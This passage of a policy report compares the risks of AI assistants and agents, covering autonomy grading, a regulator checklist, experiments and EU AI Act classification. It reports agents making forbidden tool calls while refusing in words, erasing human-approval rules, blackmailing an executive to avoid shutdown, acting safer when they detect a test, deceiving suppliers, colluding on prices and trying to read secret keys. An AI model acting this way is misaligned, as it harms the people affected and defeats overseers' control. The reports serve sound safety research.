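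Mistakes also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words came in, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The planted errors did not have this effect on models that reason before they answer. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, one wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

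Steps differ in difficulty too. *LEAD* (2026) measured errors at each step of long puzzles and found that most steps had almost none, while two OpenAI models failed at a few "hard steps" more than half the time. Running the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer did not help with these steps, because the model kept making the same mistake.

These departures can push the true success rate in either direction, even if average reliability stays at 99%. If 49 of the 50 steps always succeed and one fails half the time, only 50% of runs are free of mistakes, rather than 61%. If instead mistakes cluster, so that one run in ten contains five and the others contain none, 90% of runs are free of mistakes.

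*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that correlated errors make long tasks exponentially less reliable than the formula predicts. The clustering example shows that correlation alone does not have this effect, though an error rate that rises during the task would. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the formula as a baseline rather than a law. It concludes that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. In a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong and rarely recovered. An average success rate would hide those runs, so a regulator should also ask about the worst ones.

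Tests of single steps are therefore a poor substitute for tests of whole tasks. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes measuring the gap as the natural logarithm of the expected success rate divided by the observed one. If step tests predict 61% and the agent completes 45% of full tasks, the result is ln(0.61/0.45), or about 0.30. A positive result means the agent does worse than expected from its step tests, but it does not identify the cause.

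Mistakes can also take a long time to show. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible two-thirds of the run later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, but in most of them no agent acted on it. Resetting the agent to its state before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. An AI model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, the study doesn't measure how often agents fail.

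### Grading four properties of the system

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals are to plan and carry out, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. The autonomy scale is adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. The "principal" in the table is the person or group that directs the system.

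| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the others | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged and ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | A group of closely related tasks |
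| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | A complex goal, broken into subgoals and pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them | Many subgoals to balance and put in order, some of them hard in themselves | Most domains of human cognitive work |
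| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | All of the above, plus generating its own goals without limit and interpreting vague objectives | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy (E) combines the system's impact with the kind of environment it works in. A system that can only observe gets E.0, and one with constrained impact in a simulated environment gets E.1. Intermediate impact adds one point and comprehensive impact adds two. A "mediated" environment, in which the system affects the outside world only through people, also adds one point, and a physical environment adds two. A system with comprehensive impact in a physical environment therefore gets E.5.

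Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the dimensions to compare real products. They grade ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, at A.2, E.2, GC.3 and G.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3. A Waymo self-driving car has higher autonomy and efficacy (A.4 and E.4) but lower generality (G.2), because all its tasks are driving tasks.

### Grading the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade only autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Each of their five levels corresponds to a role for the user:

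| Level | User's role | How the user and agent divide the work |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides. The agent helps on request, and carries out its own suggestions only after the user approves them. |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take over at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
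| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or an action that needs approval. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision. The user can only read its logs or shut it down. |

To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues follow one request through all five levels while keeping the model, tools and computer the same. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At L2, they divide up the reading and analysis. At L3, the agent proposes a plan and asks which areas to explore further. At L4, it asks only for things like a login or approval of the report's format. At L5, it delivers a finished report without consulting the user.

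The "user" in this scheme may be another AI agent, so an L1 agent could take all its orders from an L5 agent, with no person involved in either one's decisions. A regulator who relies on these levels needs to check whether the user is human.

### Grading the two deployments

Applied to Deployments A and B, the schemes give roughly these grades:

| Dimension | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
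| Autonomy | A.1: one task, on request | A.4: the whole job in normal circumstances; A.3 if the employer makes the critical choices |
| Efficacy | E.2: limited impact, through the reader | E.3: lasting changes to records, diaries and applicants' prospects |
| Goal complexity | GC.1: one direct goal | GC.4: many subgoals that depend on one another |
| Generality | G.1: summarising only | G.2: a group of recruitment tasks |
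| User's role | L1: operator | L4: approver; L3 if the agent asks for the employer's preferences; L5 if the employer can only watch |

The efficacy grade for Deployment B is the least certain. Sending a rejection email affects the applicant directly but moves no object, so it fits neither a mediated environment, where people stand between the system and the world, nor a physical one, where the system handles objects. The closest precedent is E.3, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude with tools even though it could act directly through other software. They also suggest that the scale may need more factors, including reversibility.

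The role-based levels are easier to check against a contract or a settings page than the four-dimensional scheme, and they change when an employer switches off an approval step. But they leave out what the agent can do. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this by separating autonomy from "agency", which depends partly on an agent's tools. Their example is an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, which gives it high autonomy and low agency. Graded on the user's role alone, it would rank above an agent that has access to a company's bank account but asks before each payment. The four-dimensional scheme records the difference in what the two agents can do, but it requires more judgements on which two assessors might disagree.

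An agent can also have a low autonomy grade and wide permissions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, managed files and ran commands on a computer. It places them at only L2 on the L0 to L5 scale that Mirsky proposed in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), because they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them. To reach L3 on that scale, an agent must be able to hand control back to a person on its own initiative. A more capable agent would get a higher grade and might be safer.

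A level number therefore means little unless the rule names the scale. The labels are also inconsistent. The scheme by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) discusses, labels the AI a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. The scheme by Feng and colleagues instead labels the user, who is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

### Checking a claimed grade

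A provider has an incentive to report a low autonomy level, so regulators need a way to check it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring the code that runs the agent, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent on tasks. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step but object that it does not capture how the agent and its user interact.

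In one proposed test, the agent first works without help. The testers then add more user involvement in each round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. An outside body could issue a certificate stating the maximum level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew it after a change to the agent's tools or environment.

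This test measures how much help an agent needs, but an employer may give it less. Records of actual use would help show how much it gets. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that the company's coding agent was working on its own for longer than before. A grade assigned at launch may therefore become too low as customers change how they use the product.

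### Whether autonomy is a scale

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely. The framework uses Feng and colleagues' levels to help companies sort their own agents by risk.

Osmond and Jego consider this approach a fallacy. They argue that an ordinary chatbot becomes an agent when a developer puts the model in a loop and connects it to tools, and that this is a change in kind rather than a gradual shift as people become less involved. They criticise the EU AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" for placing chatbots and agents on one spectrum. They also warn that if regulators reserve the word "agentic" for levels 4 and 5, an agent at level 3 that already plans and acts through tools could escape the rules.

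They are right that the loop matters and that a regulator can check for it without a scale. They also describe autonomy as the absence of human confirmation between the model's output and the execution of a command, but that absence can be partial. Deployment B might need approval for job offers but not for interview times, or for every email in its first month and none afterwards. Products with the same loop can therefore differ a great deal in how much they do alone. It makes sense to ask first whether the system has a loop and tools, and then which actions it can take without a person's approval.

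An agent's autonomy may differ from one action to the next within a single product, so giving it a single autonomy level can be misleading. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, set up an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The agent resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer; these are low-risk and reversible, such as password resets. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and waits for an engineer to approve the fix. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

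### A checklist for regulators

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task under EU law is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than to classify its architecture. IMDA's similar list of risk factors separates those that make a failure more harmful, such as irreversible actions, from those that make one more likely, such as a complex task. Access to external systems counts as both.

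The following checklist combines these ideas with the approval points from the grading schemes. The answers for Deployment B assume the employer has added no restrictions.

| Item | What to record | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every tool and connected system, and which of them bring in text from outsiders | None, though the uploaded document may come from an outsider | Mailbox, calendar, applicant database and browser; most bring in outside text |
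| Permissions | Whether each tool can read, change, send or delete, and what enforces the limits | Reads the uploaded document | Reads and sends email, edits records, makes bookings and uses websites |
| Reversibility | Which actions someone can undo, how quickly and at what cost | No actions to undo | Interviews can move; a sent rejection cannot be recalled |
| Duration | Steps, running time and number of outside changes, in typical and extreme runs | One step, a few seconds | Possibly hundreds of steps over several weeks |
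| Memory | What the system keeps between runs, and who can read or alter it | Nothing | Applicants' details and notes on earlier steps |
| Affected third parties | Who is affected besides the user, and how they can report a mistake | People the document mentions, if the reader acts on the summary | All applicants, and anyone else whose details the agent looks up |
| Human approval | Which actions wait for a person, and what that person sees | The reader decides what to do with each summary | None |

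Duration should be measured in more than one way. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but Wang and colleagues count only two that changed anything outside the agent: renaming the account and messaging the wrong person. A limit on running time alone would not have prevented either.

What enforces each permission also matters. IMDA recommends building approval requirements into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its written instructions. If Deployment B's prompt forbids deleting records but its database account allows it, the regulator should note that Deployment B can delete them.

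Adding the answers into a total score would be a mistake, because ten tools that can only read public web pages may matter less than one tool that can send a rejection without approval.

### Borderline products

A chatbot that can search the web is an agent by some definitions. It has a tool and may use it in a loop, choosing its own search terms, reading the results and searching again. However, its permissions are narrow, and the user reads the answer before acting on it. A reasonable grade would be close to ChatGPT-3.5's, at A.2 and E.2, and the chatbot's user is mostly an operator. The checklist still reveals two risks that Deployment A does not have. A web page may contain text that manipulates the answer, and a search query may disclose something private to the search company. If the provider also lets the chatbot fill in forms and press buttons, it can place orders or post messages,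 and its permissions are much closer to Deployment B's.

A summariser that emails its summaries looks more like Deployment A. Suppose it makes one pass through each document, and ordinary software then sends the result to a fixed list of clients. It has no loop and chooses no intermediate goals, so Osmond and Jego would not count it as agentic, and its goal complexity is still GC.1. But nobody reads the summary before it leaves the company. An invented figure or a confidential detail would reach every client, and the company could not take it back.

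A rule that applied only to agents would cover the chatbot but miss the summariser, which may be riskier. Showing each summary to an employee before it goes out would make the summariser much like Deployment A again. Letting the model choose the recipients would move it further from Deployment A, because a sentence hidden in a document could then influence where the summary goes.

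## Evidence that the same model carries different risks as an assistant and as an agent

The fairest way to test whether a model carries different risks as an assistant and as an agent is to run the same model in both roles and compare what goes wrong. Few studies do exactly this. Most research on agents tests only agents, so it measures how often they fail but not whether the same model would have done less harm as an assistant.

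### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) came closest to this design in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave them to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model received each request once as ordinary chat and once with tools available, such as one that changes a student's grade or retrieves a patient's record. A program checked every tool call against a list of 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data or skipping a required authorisation.

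| Model | Requests not refused in chat | Requests that led to an unsafe tool call | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Gupta and colleagues emphasise the last column, which shows that every model made unsafe tool calls in response to requests it had refused in chat. A regulator who tested only the chat version of Qwen would see it refuse three-quarters of the harmful requests, but would not learn that it acted on half of those once it had tools.

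However, the last column counts only changes for the worse, so it leaves out cases where a model complied in chat but made no unsafe call when it had tools. Comparing the first two columns covers both. Qwen made unsafe calls about 2.2 times as often as it failed to refuse in chat, and Llama about 1.2 times as often. The other three models made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse, and Command R only a third as often. These ratios are rough, because a chat answer that isn't a refusal may still contain little of use, while an unsafe call could expose a patient's record. But they show that tools don't make every model more likely to go along with a harmful request.

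Much of the variation comes from how often each model uses tools. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools for 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. An agent can therefore have a low failure rate because it rarely calls tools.

The experiment has other limits. The prompts for the tool setting named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. The researchers recorded the tool calls without carrying them out, and each test ended after a single step. The five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

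### Refusing in words while acting

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested more capable models in *Mind the GAP*, a different paper from Osmond and Jego's *Mind the Gap*. They gave tools to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and tried to get them to misuse the tools in six fields, one of which was employment. With an ordinary system prompt, Claude made no forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs. The other models did so in 21% to 33% of runs.

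Claude led mostly because it used no tools in 74% of its runs. When the researchers counted only runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 24% of them. The models did best in employment, one of six fields tested, but on average they made a forbidden call in 44% of employment runs.

In some runs, a model refused the request in its final message after making the forbidden call. This happened in 219 cases even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. Someone who read only the messages would have recorded these runs as safe. The count includes runs in which a model looked something up and then declined to share it, so not every case is a contradiction. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) addresses this by checking for a refusal in the same turn as the call. In tests of open-weight models, 33.6% of the harmful calls came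 with a written refusal in that turn.

These two studies compare a model's words with its actions in the same run. They are good evidence that regulators should inspect tool calls, but neither measures how much more harm a model does as an agent than as a chatbot.

*SafeSearch* (2025) compared language models with search agents built from them and found that the agents could be significantly more harmful. Harmful answers were more common when the agent ran a search, and more common still when the search terms were unsafe. But developers often train search agents further to make them more useful, and *SafeSearch* found that this training reduced safety, so some of the difference may come from changes to the model rather than from the search tool.

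### More steps without more power

An agent has both a loop and tools, and the loop may matter less than the tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models without a scaffold and with three different scaffolds. The four safety tests covered social bias, truthfulness, refusals, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user appears to believe). None of the scaffolds could search the web or change anything outside the conversation.

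| Setting | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers once | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the prompt | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

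The first two scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The drop under map-reduce is partly an effect of the test format, because three of the four tests were multiple-choice and the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split up a question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing the same questions from multiple-choice to open-ended moved scores by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points, so a change of format alone can look like a change in safety.

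The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each combination of model and scaffold.

Together with the results of Gupta and colleagues, this suggests that tools which can change records or send messages add more risk than extra steps do. Nobody has tested that directly, and the two studies used different models and questions.

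### Boiling the Frog

In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) studied a danger that testing single requests would miss. After asking an agent for several harmless changes, a user may ask for a dangerous one, and the agent may treat it as more of the same work.

The benchmark, published in May 2026, contains 157 simulated office conversations, most between 4 and 20 turns long. The agent can list, read and write files in a closed workspace. The user usually begins with ordinary requests, such as summarising a policy or updating a figure, and later asks for a change that would create a risk. In one scenario, a file sets out who must approve a new AI model before release, and the agent fails if the file no longer requires human approval. Twenty-two of the conversations contain only harmless requests, to check that the agent can do the job.

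A failure counts only if the file ends up in an unsafe state that the researchers defined in advance. The agent's messages do not affect the score. Nine models failed in 44.4% of 1,403 scored cases. The researchers also ran four of the models in other companies' or developers' scaffolds:

| Model | Failures in the benchmark's own scaffold | Failures in other scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | Hermes 91.0%; OpenClaw 91.0% |
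| Seed 2.0 Lite | 87.2% | |
| Devstral 2512 | 50.6% | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.8% | |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0% | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | Codex 3.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.6% | Hermes 21.8%; OpenClaw 23.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | Claude Code 24.4% |

In another 278 cases, the agent changed the file but the judge could not decide whether the result was unsafe. The benchmark counts these as non-failures, so the overall figure is conservative. If all of them had been unsafe, the failure rate would have been 64%.

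The choice of scaffold made little difference for three of the four models. GPT-5.3 Codex failed much less often in the Codex scaffold, but it also nearly stopped making the harmless changes users asked for. Its score for combining useful work with safe behaviour fell from 68.5% to 0.6%.

Failure rates depended heavily on the subject, which a single average for each model would hide. In scenarios about losing control of AI systems, such as the one about release approvals, models failed 93.3% of the time on average, and even Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 80% of the time. In scenarios on the EU AI Act's high-risk areas, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM 5.1 each failed 10% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite failed every time.

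*Boiling the Frog*, by Bisconti and colleagues, has no chat-only version of its scenarios, so it can't establish that the models would have been safer as assistants. It does include one indirect comparison. In a text-only benchmark of single requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 8.9% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the paper's own scenarios on the same subject, it failed 40% of the time. But changing a laboratory's review procedure is a different task from explaining how to make a weapon, so the gap may have little to do with access to tools.

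The evidence on gradual pressure is also suggestive. Agents failed less often when the risky request came in the first turn than when it came later, and they failed most often when it came between turns 3 and 10. But the early and late requests came from different scenarios, so some of the later ones may have been harder to recognise as dangerous.

### Agents in charge of a shop

Anthropic's shop trials had an agent deal with real customers. In the first, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, its model Claude ran a small vending business in the company's office. It had to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it found suppliers for speciality drinks but sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone pointed out that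 it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported a second trial that used newer models, better tools and another AI agent acting as chief executive. The business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. According to Futurism, it had started with $1,000 and also ordered several bottles of wine.

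The Journal's trial is useful because the customers changed while the model and scaffold stayed the same. A company that had tested the agent only on its own staff would have expected a much better result. But two offices are a very small sample, and the trial did not include an assistant that only recommended prices to a human shopkeeper.

An assistant that was too eager to agree might have had less effect, because it would have given bad advice, whereas an agent with a cash balance can give away the stock. Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the trials, ran other vending agents in 2025. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money, and that none had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff. In Gringras's tests, models that answered directly resisted the user's opinion on only 33.8% of the sycophancy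 questions.

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulated vending business. Petersson introduced the first version in *Vending-Bench* (2025). The agents' breakdowns in that version did not coincide with the model running out of room for its earlier notes, so lack of memory did not seem to cause them. The current version starts with $500 and runs for a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

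In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best score on the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models that month. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result.

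Models have sometimes made higher profits while dealing dishonestly. All three of the newer models deceived suppliers: Claude Opus 5.5 invented past prices to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

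Models under the same pressure can also behave differently. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents ran a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. When the agents had performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that would inflate revenue or profit. The trades required a partner, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part.

In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent and run their own businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece at the end of November 2026. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, largely because it spent so little. Most new businesses would also lose money in their first 77 hours, so this is weak evidence about competence, but it suggests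 that the simulated profits may not carry over to a real market.

### Blackmail in a staged company

In a June 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive who planned to shut it down that afternoon was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

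These percentages apply only to this scenario and do not estimate how often a model would act against its users in an office. The researchers had arranged the emails so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic knew of no similar case in ordinary use. The experiment did show that a model with access to email could act against its own users without anyone asking it to.

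Models may also recognise a staged test. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. A model that notices a test may therefore look safer than it is. Staged tests can also overstate risk, since a contrived scenario may produce behaviour that would almost never occur elsewhere.

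Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards never resort to blackmail in this evaluation. This improves on the 2025 results, but the scenario is now well known, so a good score on it is weaker evidence than a good score on a new one. Much newer models, including one of Anthropic's, lied to suppliers in September 2026, although giving a false price history in a simulated negotiation is far less serious than blackmail.

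Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included greater deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Exceeding a task matters much more when a model can act, so a developer that tested the model only in conversation might have missed that problem.

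### Harm from text alone

An assistant with no tools can still do serious harm when people act on what it writes. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a legal brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. In 2025, doctors in the United States described a man who developed bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital after replacing table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He had consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, but the doctors could not see the conversation, so they did not know exactly what advice he had received.

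In both cases, as in Deployment A, a person read the model's output before it could cause harm. The lawyers could have looked up the decisions, but they trusted the text. A reader's judgement is a safeguard only if the reader has the time and knowledge to use it.

Text can also change what people believe. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An assistant can persuade people without access to email or a browser, and one that talks to millions of people could do so on a large scale.

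Emotional dependence is a risk for assistants in particular, because it develops through conversation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate measures possible attachment rather than harm, and some of those people may have been lonely before they used ChatGPT. But a recruitment agent that exchanges a few emails with each applicant is unlikely to cause such dependence.

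### Safer agents with narrow permissions

An agent can be safer than a general chatbot if it can do only a few things. The IT agent at Dayos that resets passwords has little opportunity to give medical advice. Its permissions limit the harm its mistakes can cause, whereas the harm from a chatbot's answer depends on what the reader does next.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether enforced limits reduce harm. In some runs, software outside the model blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results. With the ordinary system prompt, the share of runs in which the model disclosed personal data after a forbidden call fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the software.

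One run illustrates why the limits have to exist outside the model. Claude recognised that a request was an attempt to manipulate it but still tried to read four secret passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would decide whether this was allowed. The controls blocked the attempt, but the same reasoning would have exposed the secrets in a deployment without such controls.

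Instructions in the system prompt help too, but less reliably. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders, the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but for Qwen it was still 39%, down from 63%.

### How large the difference is

No study supports a general multiplier, such as agents being five times as risky as assistants. In the closest comparison, the multiplier ranged from about one-third to 2.2 across models, and changing the system prompt could shift one model's results by more than 20 percentage points. A regulator would therefore have to test Deployment B directly to put a number on its risk.

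Such ratios also leave out severity. Deployments A and B may misread equally many CVs, but a recruiter is more likely to catch the mistakes in Deployment A. Expected harm is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that nobody catches and by the damage each one does. The experiments mostly measure the error rate. The two deployments probably differ most in the other two factors, which depend on permissions and human supervision.

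The evidence is thinnest for the models and settings that matter most in late 2026. None of these studies compares a current frontier model as an assistant and as an agent on the same tasks while also letting the agent carry out its actions and tracking the consequences for the people affected. Trials such as the one at the Wall Street Journal record what went wrong but involve too few deployments to estimate how often failures occur. Accident reports cannot be used to estimate this either, because nobody publishes how many agents ran without an accident.

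An employer could run a better and fairly simple test for recruitment by using both products on the same thousand past applications. Recruiters would read the summaries from Deployment A, while the agent in Deployment B would work in a copy of the company's systems. Independent reviewers would count the qualified applicants that each process rejected. The result would apply only to that employer's set-up, but it would include both the mistakes that people catch and those they miss.

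## Classifying a deployment under the EU AI Act

Before first selling a system in the EU, the provider decides whether it is high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act. The provider relies mostly on documents it has written itself and does not have to run an experiment. It checks, in order, whether the product is an AI system, whether the Act bans the practice, whether product-safety law makes the system high-risk, whether the intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, and whether an exception applies. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, can overrule the provider's classification.

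### The Commission's draft guidelines

Article 6 gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months late. The draft has separate parts on general principles, regulated products and the list of sensitive uses. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the public consultation closed on 23 July after a month's extension, and the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December. The classification checklist on its help site, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, refers readers to the draft.

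Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the guidelines anyway, so a provider that departs from them will need to document sound reasons for doing so. The draft also predates the July 2026 amendment, which changed one of the definitions it interprets.

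### AI systems and banned practices

Deployments A and B both pass the first check, which mainly excludes ordinary software. An employer's spreadsheet that adds two points for a degree and one for each year of experience is probably outside the Act, even if it determines who gets an interview, because it follows a fixed formula and infers nothing.

The provider then checks the system against the prohibited practices in Article 5. If a system is both banned and on the high-risk list, the ban prevails, and no safeguard makes the system lawful. The European Commission highlights for employers the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace. It says that inferring emotions from a face, a posture or a way of typing involves biometric data, but inferring the mood of a written text does not. Software that estimates employees' stress from their keystrokes could therefore be illegal, while software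 that analyses the tone of their emails probably does not count as emotion recognition.

Most of the bans concern a purpose or a practice, but the new ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes also depends on what a system can do. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added this ban. A provider may not release a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such images without significant technical modification, unless it has reasonable safeguards. This applies even if the provider never intended the system for that purpose. The test for high-risk systems has no general rule of this kind.

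### Products and safety components

Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws, which cover products such as lifts, cableways and radio equipment. A system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

In July 2026, the European Union clarified what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. An AI system also qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Otherwise, AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify. For example, software that predicts a lift's next call to shorten waiting times would normally not be a safety component, but it would be one if a fault in it could open the doors between floors.

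The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Deployments A and B are office software rather than regulated products, so neither is high-risk by this route. The definition of a safety component can still matter for office software, because the list of sensitive uses includes safety components in critical infrastructure.

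### The list of sensitive uses

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has a closed list of specific uses. A system is high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes one of these uses, so working in a listed area is not enough.

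Employment has two entries. The first covers recruitment and selection, in particular placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The second covers managing existing workers, including deciding on promotions and dismissals, allocating tasks based on personal traits, and monitoring performance.

According to the European Commission, the recruitment entry covers, for example, software that searches social media for candidates and platforms that rank self-employed tradespeople for customers. It does not cover software that only checks advertisements for discriminatory wording or systems that answer new employees' questions about company policy.

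An AI tool that helps a candidate adapt a CV to a vacancy is also outside the list, because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees its advice. If a product used the same model to compare that CV with the job description for an employer, it would be high-risk.

The provider has to classify the system by its intended purpose before anyone uses it, so a recruitment tool is high-risk from the day it goes on sale.

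### Products sold for any purpose

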